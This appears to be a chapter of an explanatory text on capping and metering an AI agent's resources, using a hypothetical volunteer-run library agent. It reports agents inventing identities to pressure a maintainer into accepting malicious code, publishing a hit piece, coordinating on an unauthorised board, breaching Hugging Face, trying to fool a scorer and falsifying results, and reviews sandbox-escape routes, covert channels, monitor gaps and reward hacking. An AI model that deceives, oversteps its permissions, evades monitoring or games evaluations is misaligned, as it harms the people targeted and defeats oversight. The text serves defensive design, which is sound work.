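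The second case involves deliberate deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that the agents caused real harm.

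AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and deliberately given the agents internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The case therefore shows that such behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence about how often a released model would behave this way.

A general security monitor was the first meter to register anything, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then the agent had submitted the code. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the alarm might not have gone off. A meter on tokens or money would have shown an agent working hard on a difficult task. A message count would have included the invented people as separate senders unless the operator could trace them all to the agent.

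Limiting each agent to one identity would have come closest to preventing the deception. To enforce that limit, the operator has to keep the agent from opening accounts. A list of permitted web addresses may not be enough, because a site the agent needs for its work may also let visitors sign up. It is safer for the harness to hold the login and add it to each request, so that the agent can't act under any other name.

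In these tests, one agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The accounts were a stock that outlasted the run in which the agent created them, so resetting the meters after each run would leave them out.

Agents can also damage people's reputations. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes turning down a code change from an AI agent. By his account, the agent then looked into his past work and published an article attacking his character, to shame him into accepting the change. Nobody knew who was running the agent, so its operator could not be asked to limit it. A cap on the number of posts would not have prevented the article either, because it was a single post.

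Some projects have responded by deciding for themselves whom to trust. Hackaday's *What About The Droid Attack On The Repos?* (2026) reports that GitHub now lets a project turn off outside contributions or accept them only from invited people. *OSS Is Going Just Great* lists another response, a system called Vouch, in which people have to vouch for contributors before they can take part. These are small versions of Douceur's trusted authority. They make false identities much less useful, as long as nobody deceives the people who issue the invitations. However, a stranger who finds a fault can no longer submit the repair.

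### Attention as a budget

In both deception cases, the outcome depended on a busy person reading carefully. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance made the difference between failure and success. An agent that uses up people's attention therefore weakens the human review that protects everything else.

The economist Herbert Simon described attention as a scarce resource in a 1971 essay on organisations. He argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He suggested measuring what a message uses by the time its recipient spends on it. A message that costs almost nothing to send can take up a lot of that time. For example, an email that costs the library agent half a cent in tokens might take a volunteer ten minutes to answer.

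Simon also gave a test for whether an information system helps, which is that it must save people more reading than it creates. Suppose the agent handles 200 user messages a week that would each have taken a volunteer two minutes, or 400 minutes in total. If it asks the volunteers 30 questions that take ten minutes each, it still saves them 100 minutes overall, but if it asks 50, it adds 100 minutes to their work.

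Maintainers report that AI agents are already straining their attention. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes agents flooding volunteers with reports of security faults. Hackaday notes that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for such reports after receiving too many false ones written by AI. These are individual accounts, but they are consistent with a study of more than 100,000 developers cited by Bhati. It found that autonomous coding agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180 per cent, but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. Bhati attributes the difference to review, testing and other human work failing to keep up.

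If so, the volunteers' limited time already caps what the agent can publish, since they must approve everything first. This cap holds only if they review just as carefully when more requests arrive. Reid and colleagues warn about oversight that saturates before people can intervene.

### What is known about approval requests

Some evidence suggests that people approve an agent's actions less carefully, or stop approving them individually, when it asks often. In October 2025 Anthropic warned that users of its coding agent may develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. It reported that running the agent in a sandbox had reduced requests by 84 per cent in its own use. In February 2026 it added that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent.

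Experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching the whole run, rather than become careless, since they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. In a separate set of 6,000 coding sessions, which Bhati also cites, users corrected, interrupted or otherwise resisted the agent in 44 per cent of turns. None of these figures measures whether a tired reviewer misses dangerous requests more often than a fresh one, which is what an operator most needs to know.

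Hospitals have had the same problem for longer. A 2006 review of research on prescribing software found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of its drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct, but a doctor who has overridden nineteen useless alerts can easily override a twentieth that matters. An agent that sends many harmless requests could have the same effect on a reviewer without intending to.

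Minutes and messages are easy to count, but the count doesn't show how well anyone was paying attention. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes how a maintainer of Perl software used an AI tool to work through a backlog. The maintainer reviewed and accepted 575 code changes in 21 days, or about 27 a day. At ten minutes each, that would take four and a half hours a day, and at an hour each it would be impossible. The work uncovered memory leaks and security holes that nobody had fixed in years, but some readers concluded that unchecked code had gone into important software. The maintainer disputes this, and the number of changes is consistent with either view.

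The volunteers can test their attention by planting faults. One volunteer slips harmless but clearly wrong changes in among the agent's requests, and another reviews them without knowing which they are. If the reviewer catches all ten planted faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because a reviewer with that rate would catch all ten about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test is useful for noticing a decline, but a small project can't run it often enough to get a tight upper limit on the miss rate. The result also doesn't apply to faults that are harder to see than the planted ones.

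The volunteers can cap the number of requests the agent sends so that each one gets enough time. Suppose two volunteers have five hours each per week, or 600 minutes in total. Reading a random sample of 60 archived messages takes 120 minutes, testing that they can work without the agent takes 60, and reading messages flagged as manipulative takes another 60. That leaves 360 minutes, enough for 18 requests at 20 minutes each. If the agent sent 60 requests, the volunteers would have only 6 minutes for each. They should set aside time for the checks first, because otherwise the agent's requests would take up the time needed to supervise it.

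They also need a rule for what happens when the time runs out. If an unanswered request goes through after a few days, the agent gains freedom whenever the volunteers are overloaded, whereas if the request has to wait for an answer, overloading them only slows the agent down.

Under its list, the library agent may now use only one named identity, which discloses that it is an AI. The harness holds its logins so that it can't open other accounts. It may send the volunteers at most 18 requests a week, and an unanswered request counts as refused. Every release gets the same review on day 29 as on day 1, however well the agent has done in between. The volunteers log its accepted contributions and any ratings it receives as signs of trust, but they don't cap trust itself.

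## Checking the list for resources that were left out

The volunteers' list of the library agent's resources now runs from tokens to requests for approval. They can't tell whether it is complete by rereading it, because any resource they forgot won't be on it. Finding one missing resource would show that the list is incomplete, but proving it complete requires knowing everything the agent can use.

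U also depends on how capable the agent is, since a capable agent may find uses for things its designers didn't think of as resources. For example, the volunteers count the emails that leave their own mail server. Suppose the company that hosts the repository also emails everyone who follows the project whenever someone comments on a bug report. If 3,000 people follow it, ten comments from the agent produce 30,000 emails, none of which the volunteers' counter includes.

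### Open and closed lists

An open list caps the items it names and permits everything else, while a closed list permits only the items it names. If the forum introduces private messages on day 12, the agent can use them immediately and without a cap under an open list. Under a closed list, the harness blocks them until a volunteer adds them, provided that the list names operations such as "post a reply" and not just "the forum".

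Mistakes are also easier to notice with a closed list. If the volunteers leave something off it, the agent can't do part of its job and somebody soon complains, whereas an omission from an open list gives the agent a resource without producing an error message. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this argument in 1975. They also set out the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

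Capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s, builds a closed list into a computer's operating system. A program can use a file, a connection or another program only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the thing and grants permission to use it. It can get a new capability only by creating something or by receiving the capability from something it can already reach. An operator can therefore calculate everything the agent could ever get. Let R₀ be what the agent has at the start, and repeat

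Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {anything that something in Rₖ could create for the agent or pass to it}

until the set stops growing. For example, an agent might start with a folder and a compiler. If the compiler can pass it only a finished program, and that program can pass it nothing, the final set has three members. This set is an upper bound on what the agent can reach, whatever its goals.

Saying that the list is complete is then a claim about the boundary around the agent, and researchers have proved such claims for real software. In 2013, a team published a proof that seL4, the core of a capability-based operating system, stops information from flowing between programs that its configuration separates. The proof covers the actual code, but it assumes that the hardware works as specified and leaves out anything a program could infer from timing.

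The calculation stops being useful once the agent can email people, because the final set then includes whatever any of them could send it or do for it. Shared services raise the same problem, because other customers can leave things there for the agent to find. Reid and colleagues describe how an organisation loses controls in stages, first when its agents share an environment with other organisations' agents under agreed rules, and then when they operate on the open internet. The library agent is on the open internet from the start. A closed list can still limit which operations the agent performs, but not what people give it in return.

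### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists began looking for gaps like these long before AI agents existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. Total isolation would prevent this, but a program that can't call any other program, including the operating system, is of little practical use. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. The volunteers can't follow this rule, because they can't confine the people who read the agent's emails.

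The operating system is the one program the customer has to trust, and Lampson argued that its designers must list every channel through which data could escape and block each one. His own list contained only the channels he could think of. One was the bill for running the program, because the program's owner gets a copy and the amount can depend on the customer's data. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

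### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) made the search more systematic. An analyst first lists every attribute that more than one program can read or change. A single resource can have several attributes, such as a file's size and whether it is locked. Each attribute becomes a row in a table, and each operation that programs can perform becomes a column. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.

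The analyst then adds indirect reads. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and updates a record of the active user. Any other operation that reads this record indirectly reads the password file, so the analyst adds an R for it in the password file's row. The analyst repeats this step until there are no new marks to add.

Only rows with both an R and an M need further study. For each one, Kemmerer allows four conclusions: the two parties already have a permitted way to communicate, the channel carries nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same, or there may be a hidden channel. He also used the method on the design of a secure network device. The fastest channel he found could carry 5,000 bits a second, and a typical one could carry 20. The designers changed the device to block or slow these channels.

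Two of these conclusions are unsafe for checking a list of capped resources. Kemmerer could ignore a channel between parties who were already allowed to communicate, but the volunteers can't, because the agent can use a second channel to avoid the counter on the first, as it can with the notification emails. Kemmerer could also ignore a program that reads only what it wrote itself, but an agent's notes to itself may outlast its term, and other copies of the agent may find them.

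### A matrix for the library agent

The volunteers can simplify the method by giving each party one column for all its operations. In the table below, brackets mean that a party can read or change something only indirectly.

| Shared attribute | Agent | Volunteers | Users | Repository host | Does the list cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library code | R, M | R, M | R | R | Yes, through write access and a count of releases |
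| Forum posts | R, M | R, M | R, M | – | Yes, through a count of posts |
| Page of deadlines and financial figures | R | R, M | R | – | Yes; only the volunteers can edit it |
| Automatic test runs | R, M | R, M | R | R, M | No |
| Notification emails | M | R | R | M | No |
| Files kept between test runs | R, M | R, M | – | R, M | No |
| Users' machines | (R, M) | (R, M) | R, M | – | Only through the count of releases |

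The matrix shows three gaps. Test runs give the agent free computing on the host's machines, notification emails reach people whom the mail server doesn't count, and files kept between test runs could preserve the agent's notes beyond day 30. The volunteers can cap the minutes of testing, count every follower as a recipient of each comment, and delete the stored files after each run.

Users' machines are harder to deal with. The agent changes them through its releases and learns about them from error reports, which may contain a password someone forgot to remove. The volunteers can count releases and filter reports, but they can't list everything on strangers' machines.

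Kemmerer says that his method increases an analyst's confidence of having found every channel but doesn't guarantee it. In his own example, the table he made from an English description lacked a row that appeared only when he used a formal specification. He adds that the finished code may contain still more channels, for instance because storage can run out. The volunteers have only a general description of the host's software, so they are using the least detailed version of the method.

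A different technique can help check the result. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) analysed the design of a secure Honeywell computer using both the matrix and noninterference analysis, which tests whether anything one party does can affect what another observes. They compared the methods' strengths and weaknesses, then drew up criteria for an ideal tool.

### What OpenAI's controls left out

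In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concludes that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

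According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own sandbox, and separate controls governed its network access. Agents got software packages from an internal store instead of the public internet. These controls were meant to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic and connections to forbidden destinations, and to show what each model did on the network.

The controls treated the store as a supply of software, but agents could also leave things there for other agents to read. METR understands that the store's makers hadn't explicitly designed it to keep users apart, and that agents could use the board with only the permissions for installing packages. A matrix with a row for the store's contents would have had an R and an M for every agent. The matrix wouldn't have shown how the agents later reached the public internet, because they used previously unknown flaws in the store's software.

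The list left out one resource, the other agents. METR found that some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin the recruited agents' own tasks. The group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. A cap on each agent's tokens would have limited its own token use, but not what it could get from the other agents.

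OpenAI had some warning. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the store since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to an improvised message board. They decided the test could continue. After heavy use by agents took the store down on 4 July, OpenAI removed a shared login from new runs, blocked functions with known flaws and restricted the requests agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board using a different feature of the same store.

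These repairs worked like an open list, because they blocked what the agents had already used and left other features available. OpenAI has since removed the store from that environment and is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations, which is closer to a closed list. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to such a service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some work required packages. Least privilege would have meant removing the store from tasks that didn't need it, but tasks that did would still have had a shared service inside their boundary.

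The list of channels was still incomplete after the attack. According to METR, OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication that passed through the store. METR also found evidence that agents exchanged files elsewhere, and notes that other companies' agents have improvised boards too, as in the AI Security Institute's tests.

### Why quiet tests don't show that a list is complete

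If an agent uses an unlisted resource in a single test, the list is incomplete. Tests in which it doesn't are much weaker evidence that the list is complete. As with the planted faults, if the volunteers run the agent 300 times and it never uses anything unlisted, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent per run (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and at that rate about 200 in every 20,000 would use an unlisted resource.

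Even that estimate holds only if the real work resembles the test. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason. Short tests with solvable tasks would probably have shown very little. Testing agents one at a time would have shown even less, since a lone agent has nobody to exchange messages with.

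In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and harness that customers use. This is encouraging for customers, but it also means that a test without break-ins under one set of instructions is weak evidence of how a model will behave under another.

A failed attempt doesn't show that a route is closed. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the store, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached the public internet.

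A record that shows no problems can also be wrong. METR found falsified results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, though all were small and obvious trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warns that they made mistakes.

The volunteers can design tests that are more likely to expose a gap. In a closed copy of the project, they can run several copies of the agent together and give them a bug that the copies can't fix with their permissions. They can also leave a harmless but unlisted login in a file and check whether their monitors detect its use. If the monitors miss it, the volunteers learn that a log showing no use of unlisted resources is weak evidence that none were used.�uccessful detection shows only that they can detect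 a gap somebody had already thought of.

The volunteers therefore keep a closed list of operations in the harness and update the matrix whenever the host, the forum or the harness adds a feature. If the agent uses anything that isn't on the list, the harness stops the agent until the volunteers have found out how it did so.

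## Stating what the guarantee covers when some resources are unmetered

The volunteers can stop the library agent when it uses something that isn't on their list, but the list includes items that nobody can meter, such as users' trust and the agent's general knowledge. Whether these items invalidate a guarantee depends on how they combine with the capped ones.

Let r stand for the amounts of the metered resources, u for the amounts of the unmetered ones, and f(r, u) for the impact the agent can have with both. The operator caps r at b. This limits impact only if there is some number M such that

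f(r, u) ≤ M for every r up to b and every u the agent can reach.

If no such number exists, the agent can obey every cap and still have an impact of any size.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose impact is the number of machines that run code the agent chose. The agent updates r machines directly and persuades the owners of u others to run the same code, so its impact is r + u. If other people own only 20 suitable machines, u is at most 20, and a cap of 10 on r limits impact to 30. That is three times the cap, and even a cap of zero would allow an impact of up to 20.

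Now suppose the agent publishes r releases. Each release goes onto one test machine and onto u others, whose owners trust the agent enough to install whatever it publishes. The number of installations is r × (1 + u).

| Cap on r | r + u, with u at most 20 | r × (1 + u), with u at most 9 | r × (1 + u), with u at most 999 | r × (1 + u), with u unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 100 | 10,000 | No bound |
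| 5 | 25 | 50 | 5,000 | No bound |
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 1,000 | No bound |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To keep installations to 100, the volunteers would have to cap releases at 100/(1 + u). If u can reach 999, the cap is a tenth of a release. If nobody knows a limit on u, only a cap of zero guarantees that installations stay within 100. Multiplication is more realistic for the library agent, because trust mostly increases the effect of things the agent already does.

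An unlimited u is harmless, however, if the agent also needs a capped resource for every unit of impact. Suppose each release needs both a volunteer's approval and a signature from the signing device. If the agent can persuade volunteers to give u approvals but the device gives at most r signatures, the agent can publish at most the smaller of u and r releases, which is never more than r. The volunteers should therefore look for a metered step that the agent can't avoid and put the cap there.

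### Whether a cap pushes an agent towards other resources

An agent with a fixed target has a reason to make up for a cap. If it wants its code on 25 machines and can update only 10 directly, it must persuade 15 owners to install it, and if the cap falls to 5, it must persuade 20. An agent that weighs effort against results may instead put less effort into winning trust when the cap falls. If its impact is r × (1 + u), where r is the number of releases and u is the number of users who trust it, each additional trusting user adds r installations, so a lower cap on releases gives the agent less reason to seek trust.

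Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a related problem in employment. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure how quickly the job gets done but not how carefully. They assume that the contractor divides one pool of attention between speed and care, will work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus, and produces nothing of value without some care. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, the contractor puts every hour into speed, and the job is worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are split and will follow the homeowner's wishes. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

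When the unmeasured task would get some attention anyway, a smaller bonus may be best. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula reduces to

best bonus = value of the measured task − value of the unmeasured task × amount displaced.

Suppose an extra hour spent teaching basic skills is worth 10 dollars, an hour spent teaching pupils to think is worth 8, and each extra hour of the first displaces half an hour of the second. The best bonus for teaching basic skills is then 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6 dollars an hour. If teaching pupils to think were worth 20 dollars an hour, the best bonus would be zero.

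This result doesn't carry over directly, because a cap gives the agent no reward and would push its effort away from what is measured, whereas a bonus attracts effort to it. The same paper's analysis of bans is closer. Suppose an employee on commission spends 33 hours a week on the employer's work, 4 on personal phone calls and 3 on a side business. If the employer bans the calls, the model predicts that all 4 hours go to the employer's work and none to the side business. The employee was already working on the side business up to the point where another hour there earned no more than an hour's commission, and the ban doesn't change that point.

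With an agent, this is reassuring only if permitted work always offers it more to gain. An agent that values every repaired bug can switch to repairing bugs when it runs out of emails. But an agent that must raise 2,000 dollars by day 30 gains nothing from repairing bugs, so closing one fundraising route gives it a reason to try another.

The incentive problem returns if a developer trains the agent to stay within its budget, because penalizing the agent for exceeding the budget rewards it for limiting a measured quantity. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, found that such penalties substantially improved compliance in small models, and trained a separate model for each type of budget. A model that is penalized only for using tokens has a reason to replace them with tool calls. *Reward Hacking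 as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI agents more generally, with the designer in the employer's place.

### What happens to things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more alarming theorem about incomplete lists in AI objectives. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from growing without end. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot raises its score as far as it can.

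One of their examples is a website that values advertising revenue, engagement, variety and its community's well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for the other two, so the total falls to about 14.1.

The theorem gives conditions under which such losses have no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Then, for any level of well-being you name, the robot eventually leaves the person below it. The proof has three steps:

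1. Take all the possible states that are at least as good for the person as the chosen level. The condition on directions ensures that one of them scores highest for the robot.
2. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective mentions.
3. The robot prefers the new state. Since it scores higher than every state in the original set, it must lie outside that set and be worse for the person than the chosen level.

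The theorem doesn't show that a capped agent will turn to unmetered resources. It concerns a list of things the robot tries to increase, whereas a cap limits what the agent may use. An agent with a token cap isn't trying to save tokens, so it has no general reason to run down everything else. The theorem does apply if the agent's own goal leaves out things people value, and a cap may then stop the agent before the damage grows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting an agent's optimising power for this purpose.

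Their results about remedies carry over better. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in its score is also a gain for the person. But if the person knows nothing about how the robot works, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it might gain a tiny amount on one attribute while destroying a huge amount of another. This matches the case of r × (1 + u) with unlimited u, where only r = 0 is safe.

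Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a robot that wastes nothing can keep making things better if the person corrects its objective often enough. Like the bound on a slow meter's overshoot, this result holds only if there is a limit on how fast anything that matters can change, including things nobody is measuring.

### How agents behave when a budget is tight

The closest evidence on switching comes from a survival game. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of the same language model in a 13-turn simulation in which each copy used one unit of power a turn. The copies could draw on a shared battery. They could also tap a power grid, but their instructions described this as a major ethical violation because the grid supplied hospitals and homes. Even in the version with the least power, an equal share of the battery would have kept all four alive.

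Scarcity substantially increased use of the forbidden grid in nearly half of the 11 models tested. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it, while some other models used it often even when they had plenty of power. These models are older or smaller, and the game told them they had to survive, so the study is weak evidence about how a current agent would act when short of tokens. But it shows that a shortage of a permitted resource can lead some models to use a forbidden one.

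A tight budget can also change how much risk an agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an assistant whose budget is a user's remaining goodwill. The conversation ends when the goodwill runs out, and the assistant bears no losses beyond that point.

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average as the assistant counts it |
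|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant chooses the extreme answer because it can lose only 10 of the 100 points at stake. If more rounds remain, wanting to keep going can make it more cautious instead. A token budget differs from goodwill because good results don't replenish it, but the warning still applies if an agent is about to lose its chance to act and won't suffer the losses from a reckless last attempt.

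Agents also often fail to detect that they are running short. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to estimate at each step of a recorded run how much more they would need to finish. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task. In runs that ended in failure, the models still mostly predicted success when they had used 60 per cent of the budget.

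Telling an agent its budget doesn't ensure that it spends sensibly. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave each tool a price and each task a budget. On tasks that a cheap search could answer, Claude Sonnet overspent 74 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99 per cent. GPT-5.4 spent little but answered only a quarter of these tasks correctly. When the researchers raised its budget to cover an expensive tool it needed, it used the tool only 3 per cent of the time.

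*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a model that reasoned for about 8,000 tokens regardless of the budget in its instructions. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that cutting off the reasoning from outside gave stronger control than instructions did. The volunteers should therefore enforce their caps in software and set them high enough that ordinary work rarely reaches them. They should also watch the unmetered resources most closely when a capped resource has nearly run out.

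### What to do about an item without a meter

Removing the channel is the surest remedy, because it sets that part of u to zero and nobody has to estimate it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employer can ban an activity more easily than limit it, which is why many offices forbid personal calls instead of restricting them to 2 per cent of the working day. But the operator loses the channel's benefits. An agent without email, for example, can't answer users. Removal fails if another route reaches the same people, as the repository host's notification emails do.

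If the agent needs the channel, the operator can cap something countable, such as the number of people it contacts. This limits u only if each contact has a known maximum effect. Harm has no such maximum, since the agent may obtain a password with one email. The cap also blocks helpful messages.

The volunteers could instead assume the worst, that the agent can talk any of them into approving anything, and require every release to pass automated tests that no volunteer can waive. This avoids having to meter persuasion, but it makes the project slower and less flexible, and it doesn't cover faults that the tests miss. If the worst case has no limit, as with unlimited trust, the agent can't publish at all.

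Audits of random samples take the volunteers' time, but they are worth doing because they can reveal a pattern early enough to end the run. They can't supply M, because they will probably miss a single important event.

The remaining choice is to narrow the claim, for example from "the agent can't do much damage" to "the agent can't spend more than 500 dollars". This adds no overhead, but it leaves people unprotected against everything outside the claim. The approach fails when somebody repeats the promise without its limits. An operator has to narrow the claim whenever an item on the list still has no known maximum.

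### The completed list for the library agent

The volunteers still have to choose some figures. Suppose they allow 50 million tokens, four releases, and up to 40 messages to each of at most 3,000 people. The token count includes what the model reads and what it writes, as in the method from *BOSS* (2026). Energy needs no cap of its own and the agent controls no machinery, so neither has a row.

| Item | Unit and cap | Meter | Is the reading an upper bound? | What stays open |
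|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 days | Harness clock and expiring logins | Yes, for the agent's own sessions | Programs that keep running |
| Tokens | 50 million, shared with sub-agents | Reservation before each call | Yes, if each reservation is a true maximum | Work by other people's AI systems |
| Money | 500 dollars, including at most 50 for promotion | Account without credit | Yes, for the total | Gifts in kind and what the money buys |
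| Rented machines | Capped accelerator-hours and outgoing bytes | Provider's bill and network limiter | Yes, for those machines | Computing elsewhere and very short secrets |
| Automatic tests | Capped minutes | Repository host's log | Yes, if the log is complete | New features of the host |
| Operations | A closed list, with no amount | Harness | Yes, for actions through the harness | What people do for the agent in return |
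| Releases | 4 | Signing device | Yes | How many machines install them, and what the code does there |
| Emails and notifications | 3,000 people, 40 messages each | Mail server and count of followers | Yes, for deliveries | Effects on readers, and forwarding |
| Forum posts | A third of each week's posts | Harness and forum log | Yes, for posts | Effects on readers |
| Survey answers | Privacy loss of 1 | Software that adds the noise | Yes, for each respondent | Facts about groups |
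| Volunteers' attention | 18 requests a week | Request queue | Only for the number of requests | How carefully volunteers review them |
| Manipulation | None allowed in requests | Model that checks for eight cues | No | Manipulation without those cues |
| Influence | No cap | Comparison of early and late announcements | Only statistically, and afterwards | Persuasion of one important person |
| Trust and reputation | No cap | Log of ratings and accepted contributions | No | Trust that nobody records |
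| Knowledge and secrets | No cap | None | No | Whatever the agent knows or reads |

The strongest guarantee this list supports assumes that the harness, the servers, the signing device, the bank and the model provider all work as intended and that the agent can't alter them. Under those conditions, whatever its goals, the agent will in 30 days use at most 50 million tokens on the volunteers' account and spend at most 500 dollars of the project's money. It will publish at most four releases under the project's signature, and its own accounts will cause at most 120,000 email deliveries to at most 3,000 people. It will learn no more about any one person from the survey software than a privacy loss of 1 allows. These limits apply only to what the agent does through the volunteers' systems. They don't limit its impact on the world, which also depends on what a release does to the machines that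 install it, what people do because of the agent's messages, and what anyone does with information the agent passes on.
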